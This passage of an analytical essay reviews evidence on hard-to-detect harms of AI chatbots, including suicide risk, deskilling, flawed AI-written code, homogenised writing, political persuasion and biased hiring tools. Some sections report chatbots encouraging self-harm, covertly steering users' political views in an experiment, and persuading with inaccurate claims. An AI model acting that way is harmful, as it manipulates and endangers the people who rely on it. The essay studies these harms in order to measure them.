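Suppose that chatbots cause 4,500 suicides a year among the billion users and prevent 6,000. The total falls from 90,000 to 88,500, so taking chatbots away would lead to 1,500 more deaths a year. If chatbots prevent only 3,000 suicides, the total rises to 91,500. Reporters could find true stories of people harmed and people saved in both situations, so individual cases can't show whether chatbots make suicide more common. That depends only on the net effect, and Mengesha and colleagues likewise say that a full analysis must subtract the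 harm that AI avoids by displacing other causes of harm.

The net effect depends on what people would have done instead. Talking to a chatbot may help someone who would otherwise have spent the night alone, but it may do harm if it replaces a call to a friend who would have come over. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring users to help, so they may provide less benefit than they could.

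A good net effect wouldn't excuse deaths that the provider could have avoided. Carmakers have to fix faulty airbags even if their airbags save more people than they kill. The provider can usually fix the dangerous replies and keep the helpful ones, but it has to find the dangerous ones first. An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups, such as more deaths among teenagers and fewer among isolated older people.

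### Population-level evidence from 2025 and 2026

The studies closest to answering the question measure outcomes other than deaths. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used social media posts in quasi-experiments, comparing people who took up an AI companion with similar people who did not, without random assignment. The results were mixed. Users wrote more about other people and expressed more emotion, but they also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Comparing each group's change over time accounts for differences that stay constant, such as a lifelong tendency to depression, but not for a crisis that began the week before someone downloaded the app, and many people would download it at such a time.

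Surveys give a better idea of how many people have had a bad experience. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures are alarming if the teenagers understood the questions as the researchers did. But they rely on respondents' memories and don't show whether chatbots made self-harm more common.

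Collections of individual cases are weaker evidence for this purpose. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review from March 2026, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. The review advises caution about patterns drawn from news stories. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, an October 2026 article by Harrison Dupré, covers a review that linked extensive emotional use of chatbots to self-harm and worsening symptoms, but also listed short-term relief from loneliness as a possible benefit. Both reviews make it plausible that chatbots harm some people, but neither provides a net rate.

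Studies of whole populations could come closer to detecting these extra cases, and rofecoxib is again a precedent. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) counted heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals. The rate was 18.5% higher while rofecoxib was on sale than before and after, and the excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal. Admissions for appendicitis, pneumonia and aneurysms didn't follow the same pattern.

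The increase in the Boston figures seems too large for the drugs alone to explain. In 2001 US pharmacies dispensed about 52 million prescriptions for rofecoxib and celecoxib. If each lasted a month, around 4.4 million people were taking one of the drugs at any time, or 1.5% of the population. Even if those people had five times the average risk of a heart attack and the drugs doubled it, the total number of heart attacks would have risen by only about 8%. Something else probably raised the Boston figures as well, perhaps a change in how doctors diagnosed heart attacks. A similar study of chatbots could just as easily find a real effect but get its size badly wrong.

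An increase in suicides caused by chatbots would be hard to detect in national statistics. Chatbots have spread gradually, and nobody has withdrawn them all for a few months, so there is no clear date before and after which to compare suicide rates. Releases of new models are sudden enough to study, but their effect could be hard to distinguish from chance. The United States has about 49,000 suicides a year, or around 4,100 a month, and chance alone typically moves the monthly figure by about 64. A 5% increase among a third of the population would add 68 a month. Several years of data would overcome the chance variation, but recessions, new hotlines and further models could also change the rate in that time.

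Variation between places might help more. *Association Between Prosuicide Website Searches Through Google and Suicide Death* used a lagged time-series analysis of US searches and deaths from 2010 to 2021 to test whether changes in one preceded changes in the other. Researchers could do the same for chatbots if providers published weekly counts of suicidal conversations by region and the total number of users in each region. They would need the total because a region can have more suicidal conversations just because it has more chatbot users.

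## Harms that appear long after use

The extra heart attacks in Boston stopped within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal, and that timing suggested the drug had caused them. When a harm takes years to appear, its timing doesn't help identify the cause, and much of the other evidence may be gone by then.

A 15-year-old who has a chatbot write all her essays may find at 19 that she can't write one at university. By then the provider may have deleted her conversations, as privacy rules encourage. It has probably replaced the model several times, so testing the current one would reveal little about the ones she used. If she has moved to a competitor, the provider can't easily ask her how she is doing. Other events in those four years, perhaps a weak teacher or a long illness, could also have affected her writing, so no one could say with confidence that the chatbot was to blame. Keeping the logs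 longer would solve only the problem of deleted conversations, and it would make any leak worse.

### Growth during the delay

A delay between use and harm does more damage when a product is growing quickly. Suppose a chatbot starts with 1 million users, the number doubles every year, and one user in 1,000 suffers a harm that appears four years after they first use it. When the first 1,000 cases appear, the chatbot has 2^4 = 16 times as many users, or 16 million.

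If the provider divides the 1,000 cases by its current users, it gets a risk of one in 16,000, which is a sixteenth of the true risk. Another 15,000 people will suffer the harm later. If a short period of use is enough to cause the harm, shutting the service down that day would not prevent those later cases.

The multiplier is 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. With a four-year delay and a doubling time of six months, it would be 256. Large services can't keep growing that fast, but a new kind of product, such as an AI companion for children, might for its first few years.

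### Cancer in the daughters

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed from 1938 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labour. An estimated 2 to 4 million pregnant women took it or a similar drug, according to the case report *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*. *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma* puts the share at about 5% of pregnant women in the United States in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

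Cancer appeared in the daughters of women who had taken the drug DES while pregnant. Between 1966 and 1969, a Boston hospital treated seven women aged 15 to 22 for adenocarcinoma of the vagina. Vaginal cancer is rare and mostly affects women over 50. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and colleagues published a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who are ill with those of healthy people. They compared eight patients with 32 women born at about the same time in the same hospitals. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the other 32 mothers had.

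A study of 40 families was enough to link the cancer to DES because the cancer was almost unknown at that age, as the birth defect caused by thalidomide had been. Even so, doctors had by then been prescribing DES for 33 years. The case report puts the risk at about one in 750 exposed daughters, so an obstetrician who gave DES to a few hundred women might never have had a case among their children, and would rarely have seen those children at 20. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) notes that the daughters also have a slightly higher risk of breast cancer. If the drug had caused only that increase, a study of 40 families would not have found it.

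Herbst's team also depended on the mothers, who could still say two decades later what they had taken. Someone who used a chatbot as a child will probably remember doing so, but not which model it was or what it told them. A provider could delete the conversations but keep a small record of each account's start date, hours of use and model versions. That would be less intrusive than keeping the text, and would give a later study some data to use.

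### Better practice, worse exams

Researchers have studied loss of skill more than any other possible slow harm of AI. It is hard to detect through monitoring because the logs show successful interactions, in which the user asks for help with a task, gets it and leaves satisfied.

In Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and they then took an exam without notes or laptops on very similar problems. The researchers randomly varied what each class could use during practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers.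 These are the estimated average scores out of 100:

| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised students' practice scores by 48% but lowered their exam scores by 17%. Anyone who looked only at the practice sessions would have concluded that it was helping. Asking the students would not have corrected this, because those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less. Those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

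The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and it answered that correctly only 51% of the time. But Bastani and colleagues found little sign that its mistakes explained the lower exam scores. They think students copied the answers and so missed the practice.

The exam came right after the practice, so the experiment shows that students learned less in an hour and a half, not that they lost a skill over several years. Students might catch up when they revise. GPT-4 is also an old model now, but a model that is nearly always right would make copying even more tempting.

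Other short experiments have given mixed results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people did worse alone after 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts that loss at about 0.42 standard deviations across 1,222 participants, mostly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. In a randomised study of 52 software developers learning a new programming library, described in *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), those with AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it.

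But Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI improved learning. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI, and then took a test without it. Those who had been given AI scored higher, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain faded among those who had let the AI do the writing. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also reports no harm once participants lost access to AI, and some lasting benefit, although its follow-up questions came immediately and were about the task they had just done.

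How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they have it. This is uncertain, because participants in these experiments chose whether to ask for explanations or answers, and the more motivated students may have chosen explanations. A provider could distinguish these requests in its logs, but it would still not know what users could do without help.

### Two years of homework

Longer studies lack random assignment. For *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but doing this is much harder with a problem that requires dragging points on a graph, so the researchers compared the two types before and after ChatGPT's release.

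Over the next eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In separate placement tests, there was a smaller fall without supervision and none with it, so the students had probably not just become faster at mathematics. On questions testing whether students remembered earlier material, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests but rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. For a student who would once have had a 70% chance of being right, that means about 64% with supervision and 81% without it. Operators of a platform who relied on its unsupervised results would think their students were improving.

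The supervised result comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers also couldn't see which students had used AI. Still, the opposite movement in unsupervised tests is hard to explain any other way.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used data on individual students. In June 2025, the education bureau of a county in central China asked 26,811 secondary students when they had first used generative AI, and teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps. The researchers compared how students' marks changed after they started using generative AI with the change among students who never started.

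After six months of AI use, homework scores were up by 18% and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Scores in monthly closed-book exams had barely changed after the first month, but by the sixth they were about 20% lower. The loss in entrance exams, which cover years of work, took about two years to reach its full size of 24% for high school and 18% for college. A four-week trial, the length of OpenAI's study with MIT, would have ended before most of these losses appeared.

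These students chose when to start using AI. The comparison assumes that, without it, their marks would have changed in the same way as those of students who never used it. But a teenager who is losing interest in school might turn to AI to get through the homework, and his exam marks would have fallen anyway. The effect is also suspiciously large. A 20% loss is 1.4 standard deviations of the monthly average, enough to take a typical student to roughly the bottom tenth. Strömberg and colleagues point out that averaging over many subjects narrows the spread of marks, and that the loss is about half as large when measured against the spread in a single subject, which is still a lot.

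The study's other results fit the idea that copying causes the harm. About four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework implausibly fast and got high marks for it, and these students account for most of the loss. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. The harm may also be shrinking. Five months of AI use was associated with a loss of around 25% in early 2023 and around 16% by June 2025, perhaps because students and teachers were adapting.

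### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Experts, like students, can lose skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. They then used it on some days and not on others, as part of a randomised trial.

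Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared only the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study. The software was off during the colonoscopies compared, so its records could not have shown the fall. The patients would not have noticed it either, and a missed adenoma can take many years to become a cancer.

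The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, or the patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall in adenoma detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

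The results for colonoscopies with AI strengthen this objection. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before its introduction, even though AI usually raises the rate. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, but it seems at least as likely that the patients or the workload had changed.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors may simply have moved their attention to other parts of the job. They think this is harmless as long as hospitals schedule regular practice without AI. In a published reply, three of the original researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating.

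A Norwegian trial has since tested the hypothesis more directly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
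|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were between 24% lower and 12% higher (95% confidence interval). The Polish study had found odds 31% lower, so a loss that large is unlikely here, though a smaller one is possible. The studies also differed in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were alternating between days with it and days without. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be real but temporary.

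*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. However, a letter about these results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, with the rate for invasive cancer more than double. The letter attributes this to the software drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The researchers tried to match the groups but did not randomly assign patients, so sicker people may still have ended up in the rooms without AI. If the letter is right, the standard measure of a doctor's skill would miss the harm, because it counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one.

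Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had learned without it, but the study included only six doctors. Overall, the evidence that AI does lasting damage to doctors' skill in colonoscopy is weak.

### Dependence and childhood

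Emotional dependence could take longer to do harm, and no exam measures it. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might see friends slightly less each month, but would look like a regular, satisfied user in the logs. OpenAI and MIT's four-week trial could measure loneliness but was too short to show whether a friendship fades over three years.

No study seems to have followed the same chatbot users for several years and kept track of those who left. Those who leave are important because the provider can't see their reasons in usage data. One user may quit because the habit was ruining her marriage and another because she has made new friends, but both appear as inactive accounts.

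No study could yet have followed children who grew up using chatbots into adulthood. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a child who started using it at eight is now about twelve. Growing up with a companion that never gets bored or offended may affect how someone treats other people at 25, or it may not. Researchers cannot check until that child turns 25, in about 2039, and their findings will be about chatbots that have been out of use for years.

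The closest long-term evidence concerns schoolwork. On ALEKS, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders, who are 10 or 11. Younger children probably had less access to chatbots. In the Chinese study, AI use was associated with larger losses among lower secondary students than among older ones. Younger students may therefore be more vulnerable once they get access, but exam marks don't measure how a child's friendships or emotions are developing.

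Supervision may reduce the risk. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms where human tutors checked the AI's draft messages and approved the vast majority without changes. The immediate results were good, but according to the paper, measuring longer-term effects on learning will need a different approach.

### Flaws in AI-written code

Code can also work when it is written and cause trouble months later. A developer asks a model for a feature, sees that it runs and closes the session. If the code has a security flaw, an attacker may find it a year later on a server that the AI provider has no connection to.

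In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues examined 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public software projects. They ran automated checks on the code immediately before and after each commit to find the problems it introduced, then looked for those problems in the project's latest version.

They found 484,366 problems. Most were untidy code that is hard to maintain, but 22,687 were security issues, such as letting outside input determine which files a program opens. The assistants also fixed old problems, removing slightly more untidy code than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

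Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share did not fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for problems less than three months old, 28.2% at three to six months, 19.4% at six to nine months and 22.8% beyond that. Developers may tend to fix a problem early or not at all, but this is uncertain because the older commits came from earlier tools and different projects. In December 2024, an assistant wrote a web request with no time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever. The flaw was still there more than a year later.

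The study had no human comparison group, so these numbers don't show that AI writes worse code than people do. Some of the flagged security issues may not be exploitable, and about 14% of the flags in a checked sample were false alarms. On the other hand, the study covered only projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub, and less popular projects have fewer people to notice mistakes.

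Code is one of the easier places to study delayed harm because software projects keep a permanent history of who changed which line and when, and some AI tools add a signature to their changes. Liu's team could therefore trace a flaw to a particular assistant long after the session had ended, without the provider's help, but only where the tool had left a signature. If a developer pastes in code from a chatbot under their own name, the project's history records it as human work.

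## Harms spread thinly over many people

A harm is diffuse when every interaction that contributes to it looks acceptable and the damage comes only from their combined effect. A security flaw in AI-written code is not diffuse, because it is on a particular line where someone can eventually find it. By contrast, if a chatbot's answers about a proposed tax lean slightly to one side, no answer breaks a rule and no user is noticeably worse off, but together the answers might change the result of a vote. Loss of skill can also be diffuse if everyone loses a little.

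Usage monitoring examines individual messages, conversations and accounts, so a provider could judge every one correctly and still miss a diffuse harm. Waiting for victims to come forward wouldn't help much either, because a diffuse harm may leave no individual with anything to complain about. The painkiller rofecoxib, by contrast, gave particular people heart attacks, even if nobody could tell which ones.

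### Small effects need large studies

The size of a diffuse harm is a simple product:

total harm = number of people × average effect on each

Suppose 100 million voters use a chatbot that makes each of them one percentage point more likely to vote yes. That adds about a million yes votes.

To detect the shift, researchers have to compare these voters with similar people who didn't get the slanted answers. They usually express the difference as a standardised effect, d, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. On an evenly split yes-or-no question the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so a one-point shift has a d of 0.02. The number of people needed in each group is:

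n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. For a d of 0.02, n is 16 / 0.0004, or 40,000 people in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. A study with 1,000 people in each group would usually miss a three-point shift, which in this example is three million votes.

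Researchers need fewer people if they know what each person thought beforehand, but they still need a comparison group. A provider's logs cover only its own users, so if all of them got the same slanted answers, the logs contain no comparison group.

### Writing that grows more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Offering writers five ideas raised their stories' ratings by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. Ratings rose most for the least creative writers.

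Doshi and Hauser then turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with up to five. The stories by people writing alone spanned only 8.1 points, so the shift was about a tenth of that range. Doshi and Hauser liken this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI while readers get a narrower choice of stories. Someone who examined any single story would find nothing wrong with it.

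How much AI reduces variety in writing depends on what people ask it to do. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors. The metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas. If writers thought of their own metaphor and AI only helped explain it, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those written without AI, although the explanations became more alike in style. Non-native speakers normally added more variety than native speakers, but this advantage was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas. Raters judged AI-supplied ideas more creative overall, so individual writers have a reason to choose the method that reduces variety.

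In both of those experiments, people could use AI only in set ways. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, let participants use GPT-5 Mini however they liked, with 200 people writing short stories and 400 writing product pitches. Participants edited heavily, and the model's first full drafts were on average 43% more alike than the texts they submitted. Even so, AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unassisted ones in 19 of 28 tests. Paying for originality instead of quality made the AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of seven measures, but still less varied than the work of people writing alone. Participants who had used AI most before the study tended to keep more of its text, so practice may not make people's writing less alike.

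A provider could easily measure how similar its model's drafts are, but that would overstate how much people's writing is converging, because the provider doesn't see the edits people make afterwards. It also has no record of what they would have written without help.

Some evidence of convergence also comes from outside the laboratory. According to the University of Chicago, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who use AI receive 4.85 times as many citations, but that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63% and reduces engagement between scientists by 22%. This is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments, because scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may work in fields where topics were already concentrated.

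Convergence is sometimes harmless, as when business letters sound the same. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made writing more uniform but left the core content unchanged, which also seems fairly harmless. It would be much worse if scientists asked a narrower range of questions.

### Small shifts in opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), first released in July 2025 and published in a journal that December, reports a political persuasion experiment in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations moved people by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.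 A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and about 30% of those claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conversations.

The other study, by Lin and colleagues, tested conversations about election candidates. PsyPost reports that about six minutes with a chatbot moved American voters by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect might differ in a real campaign.

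Persuasion can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A provider that surveyed only its users' opinions could therefore misjudge the effect on their behaviour.

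All these researchers paid people to take part. Outside a study, someone has to start talking about politics with a chatbot before it can change their mind. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of getting voters' attention. They estimated that chatbots would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional methods, but conventional methods were much easier to scale up.

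A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, and many people fear that it could quietly steer them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group got a version that argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

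| | Change in views (standard deviations) | Change in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The feared effect was small, partly because the chatbot brought up the economy in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged talk about it. The views of those who did get the hidden arguments shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument. The group with hidden persuasion also seems to have noticed something, since it rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

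The 95% confidence interval for the vote, though, runs from 1.6 points in the unintended direction to 3.7 points in the intended one, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to decide a close election. By the 16/d² rule, a simple comparison would need almost 14,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.034 reliably, but only 2,566 people in total completed the final survey.

The experiment also covered only one issue, on which few people have firm views, and Velez and colleagues expect even less effect on a more polarised one. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company that trained its model to persuade might shift views more. Influence may also be easier when the user has already chosen the subject. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, and those who received biased autocomplete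 suggestions moved towards the AI's position in a survey afterwards.

### Decisions that look fair one at a time

Imagine that 1,000 employers use the same AI tool to shortlist job applicants, and that each receives 100 applications from each of two equally qualified groups. The tool favours the first group slightly:

| | One employer | All 1,000 employers |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted from the first group | 30 of 100 | 30,000 of 100,000 |
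| Shortlisted from the second group | 28 of 100 | 28,000 of 100,000 |
| Typical difference due to chance | 6 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |

A gap of two points at one employer could easily be due to chance, but across all the employers it is ten times the difference that chance would typically produce. In total, 2,000 people have missed a shortlist because of their group. Each may have received a plausible reason, such as too little management experience. They may even have that weakness, but some of the shortlisted applicants will have it too.

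The provider may be the only organisation that receives requests from all 1,000 employers. But those requests come from the deployers' software, which may not record which group an applicant belongs to or whom the employer hired.

Employers may not be able to solve this by having a person check the tool's decisions. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed. They had shown almost no bias after some practice on their own, but working with the AI made their judgements more biased. Hiring differs a lot from sorting faces, and a recruiter has more information and more at stake. Still,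 a reviewer who sees one reasonable-looking recommendation at a time has little reason to overrule it.

Group bias is probably the easiest diffuse harm to test for, because testers don't need real job applicants. They can give a model the same application twice, changing only the name, and repeat this with 40,000 applications. This doesn't test what recruiters do with the model's advice.

### Overloaded institutions

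Sometimes AI use that helps the user burdens someone else. A researcher who finishes a paper sooner with AI is satisfied, and the paper may be good, but someone else has to spend time reviewing it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026 for its 2027 meeting. Its two previous editions drew about 800. The organisers say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions rose even though the conference had limited each author to five papers and required a video explaining each one.

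The count doesn't show how much of the rise AI caused, and some of the rise may reflect real discoveries. But the count fits the analysis by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't.

Overload can also get suddenly worse, which multiplying the number of people by the average effect doesn't capture. If a journal's reviewers can handle 1,000 papers a month, an increase from 800 to 950 means more work but no delay. A further increase to 1,100 creates a backlog that grows by 100 papers a month, so 1,200 are waiting after a year. Someone who studied only the first increase would conclude that extra papers do little harm. Courts and benefits offices could face the same problem if AI makes it easy to file a claim.

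A provider could count how many users ask for help with papers, but it doesn't know how many reviewers there are or how far behind they have fallen.

### Facebook and Stop the Steal

Social media companies faced a similar problem before AI providers did. After the November 2020 US presidential election, Facebook groups rejected the result and spread the slogan "Stop the Steal". On 6 January 2021, a crowd attacked the Capitol. An internal Facebook task force reviewed how the company had handled the movement, and BuzzFeed News published the task force's full report that April.

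The first group appeared on election night, and Facebook disabled it because of the hate and incitement in its comments, but others quickly replaced it. Staff assessed each group and page separately and could remove one only after it had passed a threshold for violations. Most individual posts and comments broke no rule, even when hate and misinformation surrounded them. The task force concluded that the early focus on individual violations had made the company miss the harm in the wider network, which was "more than the sum of its parts".

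The coordination was much clearer when investigators examined the groups together. Of the people who joined, 67% came through invitations, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. In the largest group, 137 people each brought in about 500 or more others, and 88 of them also ran other Stop the Steal groups. Facebook had limited how many people a user could invite, but the groups still grew substantially.

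Even with a better map of the network, Facebook would still have had to decide what to do about it. Most of the organisers were real people using their own accounts, and the company had little policy on harmful coordination by such users. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* reports that Facebook's emphasis on fake accounts held it back. The task force also admitted that it had been very difficult at the time to tell a coordinated campaign from frightened users expressing themselves. The distinction matters because a company that removes lawful posts for their combined effect could silence a legitimate protest in the same way.

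The precedent only partly fits AI. Members of a movement invite and message one another, and the platform logs those interactions. People whom a chatbot nudges in the same direction may never have interacted, so an AI provider would have no network to map.

### Whether diffuse harm is speculation

A sceptic could say that a diffuse harm nobody has measured is speculation, since multiplying by a billion users makes any tiny effect look large, whether it is a harm or a benefit. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* argues that a small bias, repeated in billions of daily interactions, can reinforce inequality. That may be true, but it assumes that the small effects last and add up, when they might fade within a day or cancel one another out. In the basic income experiment, the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. The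 third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for hidden arguments received more than twice as many of them as the third with the fewest openings, but their views did not change more.

Most studies are far too small to detect an effect of 0.02, so the absence of a measured harm is poor evidence of safety. Sceptics are still right to ask for measurements, and diffuse harms can be tested. Doshi and Hauser needed only 293 writers to detect convergence.

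A claim about diffuse harm is worth taking seriously if it specifies the outcome, the comparison group and the smallest effect that would matter. Researchers can then look for evidence on either side:

| Suspected harm | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Finished work becomes more alike first in the fields that adopt AI first | Finished work stays as varied as before |
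| Shifts in opinion | People randomly given different versions of a model hold different views months later | A large trial rules out any shift big enough to matter |
| Group bias | Equally qualified groups get different results across many deployers | Results are the same for equally qualified people |
| Overload | Delays and mistakes increase as AI-assisted submissions rise | Institutions handle the extra work without either |

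Ruling out a small effect takes even more people than detecting one. To show that a chatbot shifts an evenly split vote by less than one point, researchers would want a margin of error of perhaps 0.3 points, which requires more than 200,000 people in each group. Velez and colleagues' result rules out a shift close to the 21 points from an open conversation, but not a shift of one point.

Universities can't easily recruit that many people. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could run such a study by randomly giving them different versions of a model. However, it would need their consent to ask about their politics, and those who agreed might not be typical.

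Outsiders can study slower changes in society, but they need to know who was using AI and when. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, found that providers generally don't share information about the effects of their models, even in aggregate. They also accept that tracing a social change to one particular model may be impossible. NIST's survey of monitoring left out societal indicators. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should connect data on AI use with long-term monitoring of its effects in each sector. For instance, with usage figures for each field of science, researchers could check whether a field's range of topics narrowed before or after its scientists began using AI.

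## Harms that happen outside the provider's service

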